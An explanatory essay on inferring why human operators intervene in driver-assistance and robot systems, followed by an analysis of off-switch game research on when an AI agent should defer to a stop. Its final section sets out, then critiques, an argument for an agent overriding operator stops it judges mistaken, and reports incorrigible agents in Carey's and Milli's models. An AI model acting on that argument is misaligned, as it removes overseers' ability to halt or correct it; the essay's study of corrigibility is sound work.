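Suppose that *q* is 1%. If the user notices 13.6% of bad commands, as Anthropic's testers did, an approval lowers the probability from 1% to about 0.87%. After 50 requests, the testers noticed only about 5%, and at that rate an approval lowers the probability to about 0.95%. If an attentive user notices 90%, an approval lowers it to about 0.1%. So we learn much from an approval only when the user is attentive.

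A long run of approvals can be misleading too. Suppose the agent runs the same kind of command ten times and the user approves it each time. If the user had an independent 13.6% chance of noticing a problem each time, the odds that the command was bad would fall by about three-quarters. But a user who has stopped reading will miss the problem all ten times, so the last nine approvals may add almost no evidence beyond the first.

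The Porsche commuters come closer to satisfying the premises, because they had to watch the road and often corrected the car's speed. If a driver went through a familiar bend without touching anything, they probably found the speed tolerable. But some drivers may have put up with small annoyances that weren't worth correcting.

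## How a machine can infer the reason for an intervention

A car that learns from its driver has to decide which corrections to learn from. When the driver presses a pedal, the car can record when, where and how hard, but not why. It can still estimate how probable each possible reason is, and revise the estimates as the driver makes more trips.

### Weighing the possible reasons

Bayes' rule is the standard method for such an estimate. The car starts with a probability for each reason, called the prior. For each reason, it also needs a likelihood, which is how probable some new piece of evidence would be if that reason were the true one. It multiplies the two and scales the results so that they add up to 1:

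*P*(reason | evidence) = *P*(evidence | reason) × *P*(reason) / *P*(evidence).

The frequencies of the reasons that the Porsche commuters gave for intervening can serve as priors, leaving out the 4% or so that were unknown or didn't fit a category. Suppose a driver makes the same correction to the car's speed at the same place on the way to work two days in a row. The likelihoods below are invented, but they have some basis. A driver who dislikes the speed in a bend will often correct it again. A traffic light that was red the first day may be green the next. An error in the map will still be there, but a sensor that missed one car may well detect the next. People seldom knock a lever by accident twice in the same place.

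| Reason | Prior | Likelihood of a repeat | Prior × likelihood | Probability after a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal preference | 53.7% | 0.6 | 0.3222 | 77.6% |
| Traffic the system was not built for | 27.7% | 0.2 | 0.0554 | 13.4% |
| Wrong input data | 12.3% | 0.3 | 0.0369 | 8.9% |
| Unintentional | 2.3% | 0.02 | 0.0005 | 0.1% |

The products add up to 0.415, and 0.3222 is about 78% of that. So a single repeat raises the probability of a preference from 54% to 78% and almost rules out an accident. If the driver doesn't repeat the correction, the same calculation gives a preference a probability of about 39%, slightly below the probability of traffic.

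Whether 78% is enough to act on depends on how bad each mistake is. If wrongly learning a correction annoys the driver three times as much as failing to learn one, the car should change its plan only when the probability that the correction reflects a preference is above 3/(3 + 1), or 75%. It should therefore keep its plan after the first correction and change it after the second.

A third correction in a row would raise the figure to about 90% if each repeat were independent evidence, but often it isn't. For example, a driver may have to brake every morning to give way at a busy junction, and a week of identical braking there would be better evidence about the junction than about the driver's preferences.

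The priors come from 17 drivers and one system, and a car that stops at red lights by itself would need different ones. The list of reasons matters even more than the priors, because Bayes' rule can only divide probability among the reasons on it, and distrust isn't on this list. A driver who brakes in every bend because they distrust the car will repeat the correction very reliably, and the calculation will count each repeat as evidence of a preference about speed.

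As a safeguard, the machine can check whether any of its explanations fits the correction well. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Andreea Bobu and colleagues built this check into a robot as "situational confidence". The robot gives a correction less weight when none of the goals it is considering would explain it.

### Cues that could tell the reasons apart

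Knowing where else the driver makes the same correction would help identify distrust. A distrustful driver might brake in every bend, while a driver with a particular taste might correct only a few. Schwager and colleagues report that the Porsche commuters intervened consistently in certain bends but not in similar ones, which suggests that most of them were reacting to how the car drove in those places.

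The direction of the correction is another cue, and a machine can estimate its likelihoods from the commuting study. According to Schwager and colleagues' figures, roughly five in six of the interventions based on preference made the car go faster or kept it from slowing down. At least 72% of those caused by traffic were braking to give way or to stop at a red light. Before the machine considers the direction, a preference is about twice as likely as traffic to be the reason. If the driver speeds the car up, a preference becomes more than five times as likely as traffic. If the driver brakes, traffic becomes about twice as likely as a preference.

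The car can often get more context from its own map. A set of traffic lights 30 metres ahead makes traffic a better explanation for braking, and a motorway exit on the planned route explains why a driver would take over early. In more recent work that Schwager and colleagues cite, neural networks separated the commuters' voluntary interventions from those forced by the system's limits. Such a classifier has to learn from examples with known reasons, which the drivers' spoken notes supplied. Without such notes, the designers would have to assume the likelihoods, since they can't tell from behaviour alone how people's goals and mistakes combine.

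How hard the driver presses is a weaker cue. Both a light touch on a lever and a heavy push by someone leaning on a control may be accidental. Many of the Super Cruise drivers who braked hard were preparing for an exit, even though hard braking looks like alarm.

Some bodily measures might help a machine detect startle. In Landman's simulator experiment, skin conductance differed between the expected and the unexpected stall, but heart rate hardly did. Researchers have mostly used data about the driver's state to predict how drivers will respond when the car asks them to take over. *DeepTake* (2020) describes a system that predicts whether they will do so and sorts how long they take into three classes. It counts a driver as intending to take over if they press two buttons before the car reaches an obstacle, so it can't be used to infer why a driver would step in unasked.

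Timing can show more than whether an input was a reflex. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, 120 people watched a robot arm put shaped blocks into holes of a matching colour, and could push the arm by hand whenever they liked. The researchers sometimes sent the arm towards the wrong hole or slightly off target. They collected 3,585 corrections and trained a model to use features of the motion, such as whether the arm was heading straight for the right hole, to predict when people would intervene.

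They then applied Bayes' rule to the possible targets. For each target, the model estimated how likely a person who wanted the block there would have been to step in at that moment. When Wang and colleagues combined this estimate with where the person first grasped the arm and the direction of their first push, they located the target more accurately than with either kind of evidence alone. The advantage disappeared when they included corrections from the last tenth of the movement. Timing also added nothing once a correction was over, because people usually let go of the arm close to the target.

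This is useful for a robot that needs to help before the person has finished pushing, but the method infers where the person wants the block and assumes they stepped in to get it there. That assumption was reasonable in this experiment because everyone had the same task and expected a bonus for each success. Timing may be harder to interpret elsewhere. In earlier work with the same participants, the group found that people tended to step in sooner, and sometimes needlessly, when the robot seemed more competent, so an early correction is not a reliable sign of distrust.

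The run-up to an intervention and the correction itself seem to reveal different things. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang (2026) analysed 876 of the same corrections. One model learned on the assumption that people saw the robot's behaviour getting steadily worse until they stepped in. It was best at predicting when people would intervene, with errors of about a second. Another learned on the assumption that the person's correction was better than the robot's plan, and was particularly good at finding the target. When Wang shuffled the order of events before the intervention, most of the models' predictions of its timing got worse, so people seem to respond to how things develop and not only to what the robot is doing at that moment.

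### What learning systems assume

Designers of most systems that learn from interventions build in an assumption about when and why operators step in, called an intervention model. They apply this model to every intervention instead of having the system infer the reason for each one.

A robot that learns only by copying recorded demonstrations soon makes small errors, which lead it into situations the demonstrations didn't cover. The DAgger algorithm, published in 2011, deals with this by letting the robot act and asking an expert what it should have done in the situations it reached. But people find it hard to give good answers while they aren't in control, partly because the machine doesn't respond to what they do. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) therefore lets the expert take over at any time and trains the robot to copy what the expert then does. This worked better than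 DAgger or plain copying in simulated and real driving.

HG-DAgger assumes that the human's action is the right one for the situation. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of how this can go wrong. A safety driver sees a collision coming and slams on the brakes. A car that copied the driver would learn to brake hard at the last moment, when it should learn to avoid such situations.

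Expert Intervention Learning, which Jonathan Spencer and colleagues published in 2022, also learns from periods when nobody intervenes. As Schwager and colleagues describe it, the algorithm counts the machine's behaviour as good whenever the operator leaves it alone. The bad period begins shortly before a takeover, because people need time to react, and ends shortly before the operator hands back control. Because the method treats a lack of intervention as approval, it will count all behaviour as good if the operator has stopped watching.

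Luo and colleagues dropped the assumption that people correct well. Their method, RLIF, uses reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries out actions and learns which ones earn the most reward. The machine gets a reward of −1 for the step just before an intervention and 0 for every other step, so it learns to avoid actions that lead to interventions. The operator only has to be more likely to step in when the machine is doing badly, and doesn't have to know the right action. In simulated tasks such as walking and handling a pen, RLIF did two to three times as well on average as the best versions of DAgger, and its advantage was larger when the experts performed poorly.

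The reward of −1 is the same whatever the reason for the intervention, so the machine may learn to avoid behaviour that nobody minded. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) describes an experiment that used a related method to train a craft on a simulated landing task. An artificial supervisor intervened according to the craft's vertical speed. In some versions, it also intervened at speeds that an expert pilot would use, and the craft learned to approach the landing area more slowly than the expert. A car that counted every stop at a red light as a complaint might become similarly overcautious.

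More recent models describe the operator's decision in more detail. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, treat it as a probabilistic choice that depends on what the person expects the robot to do. Let *Q*(*a*) be the value of the action the person would take, *Q̄* the average value of what they expect from the robot, and *c* the effort of intervening. Then

*P*(intervene) = Φ(*Q*(*a*) − *Q̄* − *c*),

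where Φ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. Korkmaz and Bıyık illustrate the idea with a robot that moves quickly towards a jar at the edge of a worktop. Suppose that the person's own action is worth 10 and that *c* is 2. If the jar is glass and they expect the robot's action to be worth only 6, the chance that they intervene is Φ(2), or 98%. If it is plastic and they expect 9, the chance is Φ(−1), or 16%.

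Unlike the simpler models, this one separates what the person values from what they believe about the robot, so it can represent distrust. A person who expects the robot to handle the plastic jar so badly that its action is worth only 6 will intervene 98% of the time, just like the person with the glass jar. The model also supports a weaker inference from silence than Expert Intervention Learning does. When the person does nothing, the robot's expected action was probably not worse than theirs by much more than *c*, which reveals little if intervening takes a lot of effort.

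But the probability depends only on the difference between the values, so we can't tell high stakes from low trust using only a record of when someone stepped in. Korkmaz and Bıyık deal with this partly by training one neural network to act as the person would and another to predict what the person expects from the robot. Only the first also learns from the corrections. In simulated tests, the method did at least as well as its rivals on all four tasks. But the simulated people intervened exactly according to the model, so these tests can't show that real people do. The researchers also ran a study with human participants and an experiment on a real robot.

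Misjudging the reason for an intervention matters more when a method applies that intervention widely. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) assumes that if the machine carried on as before, the person would make the same correction at each of the next *L* steps. This can teach the machine about dangers it hasn't reached yet, with less work for the person. The paper shows that a larger *L* covers more risky situations but makes the assumed corrections less accurate. If the first correction was an accident, the method will copy it *L* times.

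Here is what a car would conclude from two events under four of these models. In the first, the driver brakes for a red light that the car can't detect. In the second, the driver is looking away while the car passes uncomfortably close to a lorry.

| Intervention model | Braking for the red light | Looking away as the car passes the lorry |
|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Braking is the right action here | No conclusion |
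| Expert Intervention Learning | The driving just before the braking was bad | The driving was good |
| RLIF | The last action before the braking was bad | The driving earned no penalty |
| Korkmaz and Bıyık | The driver thought braking was much better than what the car would do | The driver expected the car to do almost as well as they would |

Korkmaz and Bıyık's model describes the first driver correctly, because that driver expected the car to run the light. But a car that can't detect the light can only associate the intervention with the location, so under any of the four models it might learn to slow down there even when the light is green. Under all but HG-DAgger, the second driver's inattention also counts as some evidence that the car was driving acceptably.

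### Stalled progress and clumsy corrections

Until recently, researchers had little evidence on how well such models describe real people. *Q-OIL*, published by Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues in November 2026, analyzes how eight people supervised a simulated robot arm while it learned three handling tasks. The 24 training runs contained about 200,000 transitions, or steps from one state to the next. The researchers also trained a very good controller for each task, which let them estimate how close the robot was to finishing and how good any action was.

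These participants usually stepped in after the robot had stopped getting closer to its goal or had begun to move away from it. The robot's actions when they stepped in were about as good as at other times, whereas earlier models assumed that people step in when the robot is about to do something bad. People seemed to lose patience with a lack of progress more than they objected to any single action. If so, RLIF often assigns its reward of −1 to an action that had little to do with the intervention.

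Users of web agents sometimes behave the same way. Guo and colleagues found that people stepped in when an agent kept repeating a useless action, took a few steps to break the loop, and then let the agent continue. These users intervened even though the last repetition was no worse than the first.

The corrections were often poor. Teegavarapu and colleagues scored each action by how long the task would take after it, compared with how long it would take after the best action. A score of 1 is ideal, and the average was 3.16 for corrections and 1.91 for demonstrations given in advance. In 30% of the stretches under human control, the robot ended up further from the goal. Depending on the participant, the human's action was better than the robot's in 52% to 70% of corrections, so a robot that copied every correction would often replace a better action with a worse one.

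Some of this may reflect a difference in method. The final controllers often preferred different actions from those the people had chosen. The researchers suggest this was because a task can have several good solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or the right. The score may be too harsh on someone whose approach the reference controller never learned to use well.

Teegavarapu and colleagues propose a model in which the chance of an intervention is high if the robot has made less than a certain amount of progress over the last *k* steps, and low otherwise. On data that they had not used to build it, the model identified 61% of the moments when people were intervening, while an older model based on single bad actions identified 45%. But only 17.5% of the moments it flagged were real interventions, compared with 11.4% for the older model. Stalled progress explains interventions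 better than single bad actions do, but people did not intervene most of the time when the robot stalled.

The researchers report that participants intervened when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If they were told to do this, the finding is partly a result of the study's design. The participants had also all operated robots remotely before, and nothing in a simulation can break or hurt anyone. Someone supervising a real robot near a glass jar might intervene after a single dangerous movement.

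The learning method, Q-OIL, uses corrections to guide exploration. A robot that learns by trial and error wastes much of its time on hopeless attempts, and even a clumsy correction can show it roughly which actions to try. The method therefore adds a small bonus to the reward for each step under human control. The robot tries actions like the operator's more often, but keeps them only if they help it complete the task.

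A simple bonus would have a perverse effect. In reinforcement learning, a *critic* estimates how much reward each action will lead to, including reward that comes later. If getting stuck brings human help, and help brings a bonus, the critic will start to value getting stuck. Teegavarapu and colleagues avoid this with two critics. The task critic learns only from success at the task. The optimistic critic, which steers the robot, learns from the target

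task reward + bonus + γ × (the task critic's estimate of future reward),

where γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Because the estimate of the future leaves out bonuses, the bonus applies only to the correction and can't spread back to the mistakes before it. When the researchers used a single critic instead, performance fell as they increased the bonus. With two critics, the bonus also matters less and less as the robot improves and people intervene less often.

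On three tasks with a real robot, Q-OIL's success rate was 10 to 50% higher than other methods', with almost 30% less human effort. In a harder task, two robot arms had to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack. The robot succeeded in half of 30 attempts after training with Q-OIL and in none after training with the strongest rival method, even though people took over less often during the Q-OIL training (17 times, compared with 36). One person supervised the training on the first three tasks, so those results don't show how well the method works with different people's habits.

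Q-OIL does not need strict assumptions about why people intervene because it also learns what they want from a separate reward, which it gets when the pen is in the bowl or the peg is in the hole. A car learning how fast its driver likes to take a bend has no such reward, since only the driver's reactions show whether it has succeeded.

### A car that learned from its drivers

Schwager and colleagues tested a car of this kind in a driving simulator. Their method also shifts pedal corrections earlier and averages them with the car's own plan, to offset drivers' late and exaggerated reactions. When a driver changes the set speed with the lever, the car adopts the new speed without averaging.

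The 43 participants, all regular users of driver assistance, drove a winding 4.5 km country road. After two practice drives, they completed three drives with the ordinary system, intervening as they wished on the first two and not at all on the third. They then did the same with the adaptive system, which had already learned from one of their earlier drives and updated its plan after each new one. Nobody told them how the two systems differed, only that the systems adjusted to drivers' preferences in some way.

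| Average result | Ordinary system | Adaptive system |
|---|---|---|
| Share of driving time with any intervention active | 54.7% | 23.0% |
| Share with a pedal intervention | 22.3% | 12.0% |
| Share with a change to the set speed | 39.8% | 12.4% |
| General satisfaction, from 1 to 5 | 3.69 | 4.27 |
| Satisfaction with the car's speeds, from 1 to 5 | 3.06 | 4.14 |

The fall in set-speed changes is partly due to how the researchers counted them. With the ordinary system, a driver who raised the set speed by 5 km/h counted as intervening for as long as the change lasted. The adaptive system applied the same change by itself on the next drive, and the researchers then counted only new changes. The lower count does reflect less work for the driver, but pedal use is a cleaner comparison, and the time drivers spent using the pedals fell by nearly half.

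Everyone drove the ordinary system first, because the adaptive one needed their corrections to learn from. By the time they reached it, they knew the road well and may have cared less about correcting the car. They may also have become better at using the system, or guessed that the second version was supposed to be an improvement. Any of this could have affected the satisfaction scores. Still, 40 of the 43 preferred the adaptive system's speeds, and practice alone is unlikely to have produced such a lopsided result. In a fairer test, half the drivers could use the ordinary system again instead of the adaptive one.

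The adaptive system treated every intervention as a preference, including accidental ones. Drivers who had pressed something by mistake found that the car repeated the error on the next drive, and said it was difficult and irritating to get rid of. If the likelihoods in the earlier example are roughly right, waiting for the driver to repeat an intervention once would prevent nearly all such errors, but drivers would have to make every correction at least twice. Schwager and colleagues propose a similar approach for real roads, in which the car would filter out involuntary interventions, collect data over several drives, and change its speed only where the driver intervenes consistently.

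The most common complaint was that the car gave no reason for its speed. It might show a limit and a set speed of 70 km/h while driving faster or slower because of something it had learned. Six people rated the adaptive system lower overall than the ordinary one, and several said the lack of explanation was their main reason, although they liked the adaptive system's speeds better. An explanation would also have made mistakes easier to correct. If the display had shown that the car was slowing down because of yesterday's braking, a driver who had braked by accident could have cancelled what the car had learned from it.

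### Asking the driver

Drivers can also tell the car why they stepped in. In late April 2026, Tesla began requiring drivers who take over from Full Self-Driving to give a reason, according to Electrek's *Tesla now forces drivers to give feedback when intervening on ‘Full Self-Driving’*. The on-screen question used to vanish after a few seconds, but it now stays until the driver chooses "Preference", "Discomfort", "Navigation" or "Critical", or records a voice note. The first compulsory menu offered "Other" instead of "Navigation", and Tesla changed it after users complained that they couldn't report route problems.

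Tesla can collect far more reasons this way than any research team, since it has nearly half a million subscribers, according to Electrek. But several drivers said they tap an option at random to clear the screen, often because none of the four fits. Others pressed the microphone button twice, which sent an empty voice note. In June, *Tesla cambia su sistema FSD* (Michell, 2026) reported that Tesla had removed shortcuts.

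Drivers' answers can still be informative when some drivers answer at random. Suppose that 54% of takeovers come from a preference, and that 30% of drivers tap one of the four options at random while the rest answer correctly. A driver with a preference will tap "Preference" 77.5% of the time, and a driver with another reason will tap it 7.5% of the time. By Bayes' rule, an answer of "Preference" then raises the probability that the takeover came from a preference to about 92%.

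Careless answers do more harm if they are all the same. If the careless 30% always tap "Preference" because it is the nearest button, that answer raises the probability only to about 80%, hardly more than a single repeated correction did in the earlier example. Tesla could detect some of this by moving the buttons around and checking whether the answers changed, although drivers would then have to look at the screen longer.

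The question already draws the driver's attention from the road just after a takeover, when the driver may be dealing with a hazard. A later version of the menu is smaller and leaves the rest of the screen usable. Tesla North's *Tesla Refines FSD Intervention Screen with Slicker, Less Obtrusive Design* quotes one tester who liked being able to answer later. Answering later is safer, but a driver who waits until the end of a trip may not remember which of several takeovers the question is about.

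The categories are also a poor match for the reasons a learning system needs to separate. "Critical" describes how serious the situation was, not what caused it. A driver who dislikes hard braking could reasonably choose either "Preference" or "Discomfort". There is no button for a driver who turned the wheel too hard by accident, or who took over because a passenger was nervous. The Porsche commuters could describe all this in their spoken notes, but they had to record them for only a week, and some still left poor notes.

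A car could ask less often if it first inferred what it could from other cues. It may not need to ask about braking at a red light or a correction that the driver repeats at the same bend every day. It could save its questions for serious or puzzling cases and ask them after parking, with a short video of the moment to help the driver remember.

Even a careful and honest answer can be wrong about the world. A driver who braked because a shadow looked like a dog would sincerely choose "Critical". The car's cameras may show that the road was empty, but they can't show what the driver thought was there. If the driver's voice note mentions a dog and the recording doesn't show one, Tesla could work out that the driver was mistaken and the car had no reason to brake.

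## Whether doubt about the operator weakens the case for deference

An agent that can estimate why its operator stepped in could use that estimate to decide whether to obey. If it concludes that the operator was probably startled, or mistook a shadow for a dog, it may conclude that the operator would be better off if the agent carried on. The off-switch game is a simple model for checking this reasoning.

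### Why an unsure agent waits

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe an agent that wants only what is good for its operator but is unsure what that is. It is considering a single action, such as booking a hotel. The action has a value *U* to the operator, who knows what *U* is. The agent knows only how likely each possible value is. It has three options:

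- It can act at once, without giving the operator a chance to stop it. This is worth *U*.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The operator then either allows the action, which is worth *U*, or switches the agent off, which is worth 0.

A rational operator allows the action if *U* is positive and stops it if *U* is negative. Waiting is therefore worth whichever is larger of *U* and 0, written max(*U*, 0). This can never be less than *U* and can never be less than 0, so its average can't be less than the average of either:

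E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0),

where E stands for the average over the agent's probabilities. The right-hand side is the best the agent can do by deciding for itself. Waiting is never worse than that, and it is strictly better if the agent thinks that *U* could be positive and could be negative.

Suppose the agent thinks there is an 80% chance that *U* is +10 and a 20% chance that it is −10. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 on average. Waiting is worth 8, because the operator will stop the action whenever it is bad.

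The agent waits because the operator's decision is informative, not because it has a separate wish to obey. If the operator decided by tossing a coin, waiting would be worth only 3, and the agent would do better to act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such an operator to lightning, which can also switch a machine off but reveals nothing about whether the machine was doing something bad.

### An operator who makes mistakes

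Now suppose that the operator makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. A good action goes ahead with probability 0.8(1 − *e*) and a bad one with probability 0.2*e*, so waiting is worth

10 × 0.8(1 − *e*) − 10 × 0.2*e* = 8 − 10*e*.

Acting at once is still worth 6, so waiting is better only if *e* is below 0.2. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the action was bad, given that the operator stopped it, is

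0.2(1 − *e*)/(0.2(1 − *e*) + 0.8*e*).

| Operator's error rate | Value of waiting | Value of acting at once | Chance that a stopped action was bad | Value of continuing after a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 6 | 100% | −10 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 6 | 69% | −3.8 |
| 0.2 | 6 | 6 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 6 | 37% | +2.6 |

The agent proposes four good actions for every bad one, so the operator has many more chances to stop a good action wrongly than to stop a bad one correctly. With an error rate of 0.3, most of the operator's stops are therefore mistakes, even though the operator is right 70% of the time. The gas detector gave mostly false alarms for the same reason. An agent that attributes many stops to startle would therefore expect to do better by continuing.

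Whether the agent should defer depends on its own confidence as well as the operator's error rate. When a bad action does as much harm as a good one does good, waiting is better than acting only if the operator's error rate is lower than the probability the agent assigns to its action being bad. An agent that is 99% sure its action is good will wait only for an operator who is wrong less than 1% of the time.

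*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives an example with a similarly low limit. An assistant thinks booking a hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to its client, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking a client who always answers correctly is worth 40.5. If the client's answer has more than about a 1.2% chance of being misleading, the assistant does better to book without asking. People mishear questions, and sometimes lie about what they want or deceive themselves, so a chance above 1.2% is quite plausible.

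Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare waiting to gathering free information, which never makes an ideally rational decision-maker worse off on average. Neth points out that an agent that defers must also do what the operator decides. With an error rate of 0.3 in the earlier example, an agent that heard the operator's decision but remained free to choose would carry on either way and would expect 6, while an agent that deferred would expect 5. So an agent could be willing to listen to the operator and still ignore every instruction to stop.

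Some agents may not want to listen to the operator. Neth explains that an agent can prefer to avoid evidence that might mislead it if it gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, or if it isn't certain it will revise its beliefs correctly, and any real agent has reason to doubt that it will.

### Which mistakes matter

An operator may stop a good action because they are startled, or let a bad one through because they are not paying attention. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) allow these two mistakes to have different probabilities. They show that the agent's best option then depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average values of good and bad actions, and the operator's probabilities of deciding correctly about each.

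Let *g* be the probability that the action is good, *G* the average gain if it is and *B* the average harm if it isn't. Let *f* be the chance that the operator stops a good action and *m* the chance that they miss a bad one. Waiting is worth

*g*(1 − *f*)*G* − (1 − *g*)*mB*.

This matches the proof by Wängberg and colleagues. (The statement of their theorem has a misprint in the last term.) Acting at once is worth *gG* − (1 − *g*)*B*, so acting is better than waiting only when

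*gfG* > (1 − *g*)(1 − *m*)*B*.

The left-hand side is what the operator loses through needless stops, and the right-hand side is the harm that justified stops prevent.

In the example with values of +10 and −10, suppose the operator stops every bad action but is also startled into stopping a fraction *f* of good ones. Waiting is then worth 8 − 8*f*, so the agent should act at once if *f* is more than 25%. If the operator instead allows every good action but misses a fraction *m* of bad ones, waiting is worth 8 − 2*m*. This falls to 6, the value of acting at once, only if the operator misses every bad action. Inattention therefore gives the agent less reason to wait, but never makes acting at once the better choice.

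An agent that expects its action to do harm, and would otherwise switch itself off, may do better not to propose the action if the operator might carelessly approve it.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, object that Wängberg and colleagues treat an irrational person as someone who tries to get the worst outcome. That is an odd way to describe people, but it doesn't affect the calculation, because anyone who chooses wrongly between two options has picked the worse one. The more important question is when people are likely to make mistakes.

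Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people mostly make them when little is at stake. In their model, the operator allows an action of value *U* with probability

1/(1 + exp(−*U*/*β*)),

where a larger *β* means a less rational operator. If *β* is 4, the operator wrongly stops an action worth 1 about 44% of the time, but an action worth 10 only about 8% of the time. This seems reasonable for someone who is choosing calmly between two hotels. It is a poor description of startle, because a loud bang can make someone hit a button however much is at stake.

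Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, worked out exactly when an agent should wait for this kind of operator, if its beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. Waiting is at least as good as the alternatives when

|*μ*| ≤ *σ*²/(2*β*).

With *β* = 4 and *σ* = 8, the limit is 8, so an agent that expects its action to be worth 6 will wait. If the agent becomes more certain and *σ* halves to 4, the limit falls by three quarters to 2, and the agent will act without asking. An agent that learns more about what its operator wants may therefore stop deferring, even if the operator is no less reliable.

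Designers could try to prevent this by making the agent less certain than the evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that such an agent is more willing to wait but less useful, because it makes worse use of what it knows. The loss is greater when the agent has more actions to choose from.

An agent with no doubt about what the operator wants is a bigger problem. Benavoli and colleagues prove that such an agent will never defer if the operator sometimes errs. If asking carries a penalty, it won't defer even to a perfectly rational operator. They also ran 1,000 simulations in which an agent learned a person's tastes from 30 imperfect choices. Agents that kept only their best estimate never deferred, while agents that kept track of their uncertainty sometimes did. Uncertainty is necessary for deference here, but the examples above show that it isn't sufficient.

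### The argument for overriding a stop

These results suggest an argument that an agent should sometimes continue after its operator has told it to stop:

1. Operators make mistakes.
2. The agent can tell which stops are mistakes.
3. The agent's own estimate of what is good for the operator is sound.
4. Wrongly continuing is no worse than wrongly stopping.
5. So the agent should continue when it judges that a stop was a mistake.

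Operators make mistakes, but an agent can easily overestimate how many. The reflex part of startle seems to explain few interventions, and many stops that turn out to be needless were not errors. In the earlier example, the operator rightly stops a machine at a 2% risk of harm, even though 98 of every 100 such stops are needless. An agent that counted those 98 as mistakes would estimate a very high error rate for the operator and might start to ignore stops worth making.

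The second premise is hard for an agent to satisfy. The operator with an error rate of 0.1 stops 26 of every 100 proposals, 18 bad and 8 good. Suppose the agent has a startle detector that flags 6 of the 8 mistaken stops and only 3 of the 18 justified ones, which would be impressive given how weak the available cues are. If the agent continues after all nine flagged stops, it gains 60 and loses 30. But if a bad action does three times as much harm, the loss rises to 90 and exceeds the gain.

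A detector like this may also be measuring the wrong thing, since an operator who stops the agent because they were startled can still be right to stop it. Dangerous faults often make loud noises, so an agent that gave less weight to these stops would discount many of the most important ones.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, that the agent's own estimate is sound. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines what happens when this premise is true and when it is false. In the paper's model, a person repeatedly orders an agent to take one of several actions, and sometimes gives a poor order. The agent tries to infer what the person cares about from all the orders so far, and may disobey if it thinks another action would serve the person better.

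If an agent infers a person's preferences from their orders and its model of the person is right, Milli and colleagues prove that the best such agent never does worse on average than one that always obeys, and does better unless the person is perfectly rational. The worse the person's orders are, the more the agent gains in the long run from acting independently, although poor orders also make it learn more slowly. An agent that always obeys can't do better than the person giving the orders. Milli and colleagues therefore think blind obedience has a real drawback, and give the example of a child who accidentally switches a self-driving car to manual.

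The results change when the agent's model of the person's preferences is wrong. The agent describes each action by a list of features and tries to learn how much the person cares about each one. In simulations with ten actions and ten features, Milli and colleagues removed some features from the agent's list. The agent then became less obedient than it should have been, and could do worse than an agent that obeyed every order. When they added irrelevant features instead, the agent became more obedient and still did better than one that always obeyed.

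Missing features make an agent disobedient because it mistakes reasonable requests for errors. Suppose a car takes account of speed and safety but not travel sickness. A driver with a queasy passenger keeps asking it to take gentle bends more slowly. Neither speed nor safety explains these requests, so the car attributes them to error.

In some cases, there is an order the agent will never follow. Imagine a car that can drive slow, medium or fast, and assumes that a driver either likes speed, which makes fast the best choice, or dislikes it, which makes slow the best. Medium is never the best choice, however strongly the driver likes or dislikes speed, so the car will never have a reason to choose it, even if the driver keeps asking.

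Milli and colleagues suggest a way to catch this sort of problem. The agent obeys the first ten orders or so and, for each one, works out what it would have done if it had learned only from that order. A reasonable model should fit a single order, so this action should nearly always match what was ordered. If it often doesn't, the agent concludes that its model is missing something and keeps obeying. In simulations, this agent did better than the original when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't.

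In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) shows how much damage an undetected error can do. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the wider framework behind the off-switch game. In the example, the agent can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 for half of people and −50 for the other half. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has written a plus sign instead of a minus, so that the agent values the risky action at 54 when it is really worth −50.

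There is a 5% chance that the agent has this error and is working for a person whom the risky action would hurt. In that case, it takes the risky action whatever the person orders. This lowers the average result by 2.5, and since no outcome is worth more than 2, the average is negative however well the person plays. Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help, because the faulty agent has no incentive to follow it. Carey found that a hard-coded stop helped, at least when the agent couldn't avoid the situations in which the operator could use it.

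People mostly want a stop button for cases in which the agent's estimate is wrong. But an agent that obeys only when its estimate supports obeying is least likely to obey in those cases. Suppose an agent thinks that 20% of its actions are bad and that its operator errs 30% of the time. It expects 6 from acting and 5 from waiting, so it acts. If half of its actions are actually bad, acting is worth 0 and waiting is worth 2. A stop from this operator would then be right 70% of the time, but the agent would estimate 37%.

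A supporter of overriding could reply that the operator's estimate may be wrong too, and that we have no reason to trust it more than the agent's. That is fair, and in some narrow tasks the agent may well have the better record, but we can rely on that record only if someone has checked it. The agent's confidence in its own estimate is weak evidence, because a bad model can also be very confident.

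The fourth premise is often false as well. If a bad action in the original example is worth −30 instead of −10, acting at once is worth 2 and waiting is worth 8 − 14*e*. The agent should then wait for an operator who errs up to 43% of the time, compared with 20% before. If the operator errs 30% of the time, a stopped action still has only a 37% chance of being bad, but continuing after a stop is now worth about −4.7. Neth considers an agent that plans to fix the climate in a way that would turn the sky permanently orange. If the agent is wrong about whether people would accept that, nobody can change the sky back, while a needless stop would usually cause only a delay.

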